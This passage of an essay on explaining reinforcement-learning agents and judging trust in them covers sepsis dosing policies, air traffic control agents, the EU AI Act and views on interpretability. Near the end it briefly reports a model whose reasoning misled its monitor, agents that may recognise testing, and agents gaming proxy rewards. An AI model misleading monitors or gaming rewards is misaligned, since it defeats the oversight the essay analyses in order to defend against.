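2. The second tree explains which actions are safe. Only braking is, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. The third tree shows what would happen otherwise. At its present speed, the vehicle would reach position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

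The trees in their experiments were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields. This may be the most useful kind of explanation for an operator, because it directly concerns the danger and remains faithful however opaque the agent is. However, it does not explain why the agent chose one permitted action over another, and it depends on the model of the surroundings. If the model leaves out forklifts, the shield will allow the robot to drive into one, and the explanation will wrongly describe the situation as safe.

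Other researchers describe the agent's own behaviour in rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that searches for logical rules that fit an agent's recorded choices. People first have to supply the terms, such as "the road ahead is clear", so the rules cannot mention anything those people left out. The researchers measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour separately for each action. This is more informative than a single average, which can hide errors about a rare action such as braking.

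Sometimes the best evidence for an explanation is that people can use it to improve the agent. *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) explains agents that manage mobile networks. It turns measurements and forecasts into short statements, such as that throughput is high but likely to drop. These explanations revealed faults in the agents' design, including forecasts misaligned in time. When the researchers redesigned an agent for streaming video, its average bitrate rose by 9%. In another task, they used the same information to override some of the agent's choices, which raised its reward by 25% without retraining. A false explanation would be less likely to lead to a successful repair, though a repair doesn't prove that the whole explanation was right.

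### Whether explanations help people

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with cause-and-effect diagrams, asked participants whether the explanations helped them understand the agents and whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. Participants rated the explanations highly. But people can feel able to predict an agent when they can't, and the only way to find out is to ask them for predictions.

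Anderson and colleagues did this with 124 students who were not AI experts. Each student watched the strategy-game agent make 14 decisions. One group saw saliency maps, another reward bars, a third both, and a fourth only the game. Afterwards, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. When the researchers considered each type separately, the evidence was fairly strong for reward bars (p = 0.012) and weaker for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

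The bars even revealed a fault in the agent's estimates. It predicted penalties for damaging friendly forts when it was attacking enemy ones, because it had learned its estimates while still making random moves. Only eight students noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

Better descriptions of the agent did not lead to steadily better predictions. Before each decision, the students guessed which object the agent would attack, and they saw the explanation only after answering. Their success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over time.

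Explanations in words have done better. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation written by a language model, and predicted again. The explanation made the odds of a correct answer 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation or a simpler one, depending on the comparison. If people would otherwise be right half the time, a fourfold increase in the odds would make them right 80% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly when human experts wrote the explanations instead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also found that people answered more prediction questions correctly with its explanations of how several agents work together than with a simpler kind.

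The tasks may explain some of this difference. The students in the strategy game had to apply lessons from earlier decisions to a new one, while the readers in the language-model study had just read an explanation of the behaviour they were predicting. An operator usually needs to do what the students did, because dangerous situations tend to be new.

Giving people more control over an explanation does not always help them either. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS clips with a tool that lets people search for clips of particular events. Participants had to work out what triggered a change in an agent's behaviour. After two videos, four of five people using HIGHLIGHTS had guessed the trigger, compared with two of eight using the search tool. But the search tool was good for checking guesses. Of the five users who identified the trigger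 at some point, four confirmed it with a search. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that operators may need one tool for forming a guess and another for testing it.

Few of these results bear directly on an operator's decision whether to rely on an agent. The study by Greydanus and colleagues comes closest. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the planted hints, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 11 students chose the sound agent and 15 chose the one using the hints. After seeing the maps, 18 chose the sound agent and eight chose the other. The maps helped, although 13 students still did not give the right answer. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents a second time.

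A good explanation should make people trust a faulty agent less, as the maps did with the cheating Breakout agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) sensibly measures trust separately from whether people can identify the cause of a failure, but it predicts that explanations will increase both.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose an agent is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an explanation raises the share of its right actions that operators accept from 90% to 98%, but also raises the share of wrong actions they accept from 50% to 75%. Operators will agree with the agent more often and will probably report more trust in it, but they will also accept 75 wrong actions instead of 50. Anyone testing explanations should therefore include cases where the agent is wrong and count how often operators accept its choice.

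## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a high-stakes use

Before an operator can accept or reject an agent's individual suggestions, someone has to decide whether the agent should be making suggestions at all. Hospitals and air traffic control services have both faced this decision. In each field, researchers closely examined systems that people could already interpret and found them not ready for use.

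### Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Intensive care doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn it from the records of 17,083 admissions. They built their "AI Clinician" as follows:

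1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps, and record 48 facts for each step, such as age, blood pressure and test results.
2. Sort the steps into 750 groups of similar cases, called states.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out anything seen fewer than five times.
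5. Give a reward of 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, and calculate which action has the highest expected reward in each state.

The resulting policy is a table of 750 rows, each with one recommended pair of doses. It contains no neural network, and anyone can print it, but it does not show whether the recommended doses cause patients to survive.

### Scoring a policy on other people's patients

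Trying an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous, so the researchers estimated its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Their method, importance sampling, multiplies a patient's weight at every step by

(chance that the policy gives the dose the doctor gave) / (chance that doctors give that dose)

The calculation assumes that the policy picks its recommended action 99% of the time and splits the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24 actions. If doctors give the recommended dose 10% of the time, a patient who received it has their weight multiplied by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. If the patient received a different dose, one that doctors give 40% of the time, the multiplier is (0.01/24)/0.40, or about 0.001. In this example, a single disagreement makes a patient count about 9,500 times less than a single agreement would, so the score comes almost entirely from patients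 whose doctors' choices matched the policy's.

On 79,073 admissions from other hospitals, the policy had a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Such a large improvement should have raised suspicion, because Komorowski and colleagues note that new sepsis treatments had consistently failed to reduce deaths over the previous 10 to 15 years.

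In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors in the original results. Only patients whose doctors had given neither treatment counted for much in that policy's score, and they were the healthiest. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a more dangerous version of this scoring fault. A policy that withheld treatment only from critically ill patients would also score well, because doctors rarely do this, so most of the deaths would drop out of the calculation.

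Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) point out in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that their policy is very different from giving no treatment, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also object to an experiment in which Jeter and colleagues' own agent left a patient untreated during hours of low blood pressure. The objection is fair, because that agent used a different model and different data. But a score that can rank no treatment above treatment by doctors is weak evidence for any policy.

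### A recommendation based on six patients

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) provided stronger evidence by rebuilding the policy with the original code and comparing its recommendations with patients' medical notes. In one state, doctors most often gave 30 cc of fluid, just enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 cc and a vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen in only six of the 632 cases in the training data.

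All six of those patients survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. The policy therefore preferred the rare treatment. But if both treatments had the same 8% death rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Six survivors are also compatible, at the 95% level, with a death rate as high as 39%. The rule that excluded anything seen fewer than five times did not exclude this treatment, which was seen six times.

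Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors were least likely to choose the action the learned policy recommended. In 99 of them, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a likely cause. In severely ill patients, common treatments have consistently poor results, while rare ones can have high estimated values that are mostly noise.

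One patient in the six-case state was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were removing excess fluid. The policy would have restarted both treatments, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In the model's simulations, patients also often left intensive care while still on vasopressors. This happened in 52.8% of simulated discharges that led to survival, compared with 4.9% of real ones. Ji and colleagues traced part of the problem to the original team's decision to cut off long stays after 20 steps and record the final outcome there. The model learned from this that a critically ill patient might be discharged at any moment.

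Doctors could read the model and compare its predictions with what they knew about patients, which exposed faults in the evidence. But evidence that the doses work was still missing, and reading the model could not provide it.

### From records to patients

Imperial BRC (2018), the London research centre behind the project, announced that the next step was a trial in British hospitals. The team first had off-duty doctors review the system's suggestions on batches of patient data. It next plans to run the system at the bedside with 64 patients in four intensive care units, in a study that MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists as not yet recruiting. The study will record technical failures and ask doctors whether they agree with each dose and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it.

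The study is meant to prepare for a large randomised trial, and its 64 patients are far too few to show a difference in deaths. If 20% of patients die under usual care, a trial would need about 5,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 17%.

Other studies suggest further obstacles. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) point out that pivotal moments in treatment occur in the emergency department, where the available data may be inadequate for a reinforcement learning model. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician's advice on doctors in 24 patient scenarios. The advice changed what they prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness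 were also unrelated to whether the explanations influenced them.

Komorowski and colleagues concede that their analysis does not explain recommendations for individual patients. But they call the system "nowhere near ready as a medical device" because they had tested it only on past records. The main obstacle was the lack of evidence from patients treated with its help.

### Advice for air traffic controllers

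Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Their software predicts conflicts, but no system in use suggests how to resolve them, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a small network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. They explained its choices with bar charts showing how strongly each input affected the highest action value. When the aircraft was near the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were tallest, which the researchers interpret as a focus on safety.

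The charts do not support that conclusion. In the researchers' setup, the zone is always in the middle of the map, so the agent could have learned a fixed detour from the aircraft's position alone. Moving the zone would show whether the agent avoids it, just as moving the coin revealed the CoinRun agent's real goal. The researchers do not report such a test, or one with controllers.

Learned agents have also mostly worked on a much easier problem than the one controllers face. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier agents that could change only an aircraft's speed, or only its heading. In one of the more realistic studies, the agent received a safety penalty only when aircraft came too close. Real controllers must keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction reaches the pilots.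 An agent that lets two aircraft converge and turns one away at the last minute would avoid the penalty, but the aircraft could collide if the radio failed before the turn.

Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic training course at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, to test agents against the controllers' own standards. They tested two agents, neither of which learned by reinforcement. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient plans with an optimisation algorithm. Instructors watched each agent control traffic in three 30-minute exercises, and an assessor decided the final grades.

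| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

In comments on safety, the assessor wrote that both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, but also listed one unsafe instruction from Hawk and six times when it failed to make sure that aircraft would stay apart. A test that only counted aircraft coming too close would have missed all of these. The grades depend on judgment, but when at least seven instructors scored the same 19 runs, they agreed fairly well, and at least as well about machines as about human trainees.

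Procter, De Ath and colleagues examined what explanations could add in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Controllers watched the same two agents on a display that marked which other aircraft each agent considered relevant and showed Falcon's planned routes. In one case, Hawk was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and judged Hawk too cautious. In another case, they could see that Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation, but they couldn't see why.

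The display therefore helped controllers judge the agents, which they often found inadequate. One said their opinion worsened each time an agent failed to plan early. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers' remarks, not measurements of their decisions. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) adds that controllers assess colleagues and institutions as well as tools, and recommends continuous monitoring and training on an agent's limitations.

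Hawk failed on safety even though its behaviour was easy to follow. Learned agents are harder to explain, but the more immediate obstacle to high-stakes use is that researchers have mostly trained them on simplified versions of the job.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles concern explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks.
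- Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires anyone to know what a network's activations represent. A developer might use internal evidence to meet Article 13, but could also rely on measured error rates and a description of the conditions in which the system fails.

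Article 86 also applies only to listed uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage, not to medical devices in general. A patient treated with a dosing agent would usually have to rely on other laws for an explanation.

According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14.

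Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026), so the right appears to apply already. But it depends on Chapter III's definition of high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

In aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through sector rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning is to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Separately, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that includes reinforcement learning and took comments on it until 12 August.

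In describing its approach, EASA asks for the information that users and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, explained at a level that suits the context. It does not specify any knowledge of a network's internals. NATS is British, so its regulator is the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, not EASA.

### Three views on whether trust needs interpretability

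Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it is unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, because he expects these systems to be central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy. His goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He is very concerned about deploying the most powerful systems without better tools, but he does not call for halting all releases until those tools exist.

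Suppose a hospital wants a language-model agent to change its live computer systems overnight without approval. No set of tests could cover everything the agent might encounter, and the agent might recognise that it is being tested. Amodei's argument is a good reason not to allow this. It is less helpful for deciding when to allow it, because current tools are far from his goal. The low success rate of the hidden-objective audits showed this. The hospital could also reduce the risk, without understanding the network any better, by requiring a person to approve each change.

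Understanding a system is not enough either. People could read every row of the AI Clinician's table, but the system still recommended a treatment based on data from six patients.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should put proven accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding it. Theories about how treatments work have often been wrong. Insisting on explanations could therefore deprive patients of more accurate systems.

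Suppose a large randomised trial shows that fewer patients die when doctors use a dosing agent. On London's view, the hospital should use it for similar patients even if no one can explain the network. That seems right, because more patients would die without it. But the comparison with drugs has limits, because a drug's molecule stays the same, while a developer can retrain an agent and a hospital can change the equipment that supplies its data. Even if 2,600 patients receive the agent's advice, a trial can miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. Drug trials can miss rare harms too, which is why regulators monitor drugs after approval.

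London's standard is also stricter than current practice. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, hospitals widely adopted a sepsis alarm from the software company Epic before independent testing found that it caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct. The same review presents a rival system, TREWS, as a success because the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on its alerts within three hours. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because doctors chose which alerts to act on.

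Neel Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor testing is likely to provide high confidence that an advanced system is safe. He recommends using interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

A bank that wants an agent to approve payments might have three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If they fail independently, one fraudulent payment in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same payments, one in ten does. Safeguards that all read the agent's reasoning could fail together if that reasoning misled them, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled its monitor. The bank should measure how often its safeguards miss the same cases and include one that doesn't depend on anything the agent writes, such as a fixed limit on each payment. The number of safeguards it needs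 depends on how large a loss it can accept, and Nanda's view does not settle that number.

Writers disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A trial can measure a dosing agent's results because the agent's task is narrow and its patients are fairly similar. No one can run an equivalent trial on an agent that may do almost anything on a computer.

### A worked decision about a dosing agent

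The hospital, the agent and all the results in this example are invented. The agent is a neural network that suggests a vasopressor dose every hour for patients with sepsis. Its manufacturer trained it on 40,000 past admissions, and it scored well above the hospital's doctors in a retrospective evaluation. The manufacturer wants to connect it directly to the drug pumps. A safety committee considers the five trust questions.

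| Question | Best available evidence | What would count against the agent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it competent? | A randomised trial comparing deaths with and without its advice | No fall in deaths, or only a retrospective score to support it | Refuse control of the pumps until a trial succeeds |
| What does it rely on? | Changing one input at a time, then patching activations | Doses that depend on hospital routine instead of the patient's condition | Replace the first version |
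| What is it pursuing? | Cases in which better survival and higher blood pressure call for different doses | Raising doses to reach a target that the patient does not need | Restrict which patients it advises on |
| Where will it fail? | Doctors' review of its most unusual suggestions | Large doses based on very few past patients | Restrict which doses it may suggest |
| Will it behave in use as in tests? | A silent run on the hospital's live data | Dangerous suggestions, or doctors who accept them | Deploy as advice only, within the trial |

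**Competence.** The committee asks the manufacturer to score a policy of giving no vasopressor by the same method it used for the agent. That policy also scores better than the doctors, so the committee disregards the agent's score. A trial of about 5,200 patients could detect a useful fall in deaths, but no one has run one.

When engineers change only the time since a patient's last blood test and keep the readings the same, the agent's suggested dose changes by a third. In the training records, doctors had ordered more tests for patients they were worried about, so the agent learned to treat frequent testing as a sign of severe illness. If doctors came to rely on the agent and ordered fewer tests, it would underestimate how ill their patients were.

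The manufacturer removes this input and trains a new network. The network might still infer the timing, because a reading stays unchanged until someone repeats the test. The engineers find this information in the network with a probe, but when they patch it between matched patients, the dose hardly changes. They conclude that the new network has the information but uses it little in these cases. Tests of inputs and outputs found the original fault, and the internal evidence helps to show that the repair worked.

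**Goal.** Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that rewards for medical agents are hard to design because the outcomes that matter are rare, delayed and difficult to specify. The manufacturer therefore added a small reward for every hour of normal blood pressure. Doctors write 200 cases of patients who have slightly low blood pressure but are otherwise doing well, and whose dose they would leave alone. The agent raises the dose in 120 of them.

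Improving such numbers can worsen long-term survival, as Komorowski and colleagues point out in defending their choice of reward. The committee bars the agent from advising on patients like these until the manufacturer retrains it without the extra reward. The committee also excludes patients who have chosen comfort over life-prolonging treatment, since survival is not their goal.

Doctors review the 100 suggestions that differ most from usual practice and find that many are based on fewer than ten similar patients. If the true death rate is 10%, an estimate from six patients has a standard error of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 100 patients. The committee adds a separate program that blocks any suggestion supported by fewer than 100 similar cases and limits how much the dose can change in an hour. The agent therefore gives no advice on the rarest cases, where doctors may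 most want help.

The hospital runs the agent silently on 600 patients, and reviewers find no dangerous suggestions. By the 3/n rule, the agent could still make one for up to 0.5% of patients, which is too many for an agent that controls a pump. The committee also plants dangerous doses in a simulator, and doctors accept 20% of them. If doctors did the same on the ward, up to one patient in 1,000 would receive a dangerous dose. The committee considers this acceptable for a trial that independent doctors monitor and can stop early.

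The committee does not average the five answers, because good performance on one question cannot make up for a dangerous fault on another. It approves the new version only as advice to doctors, within a randomised trial and with all the restrictions in place.

The hospital also decides in advance how the trial's results will affect later use. If fewer patients die, it will use the agent for patients like those in the trial. If deaths do not fall, it will stop using the agent. Neither decision will depend on how well engineers understand the network. If a readable dosing table does as well in the same trial, the hospital will use the table instead. Letting the agent control the pumps would need a separate trial, because this one would only show what happens when doctors check every dose.
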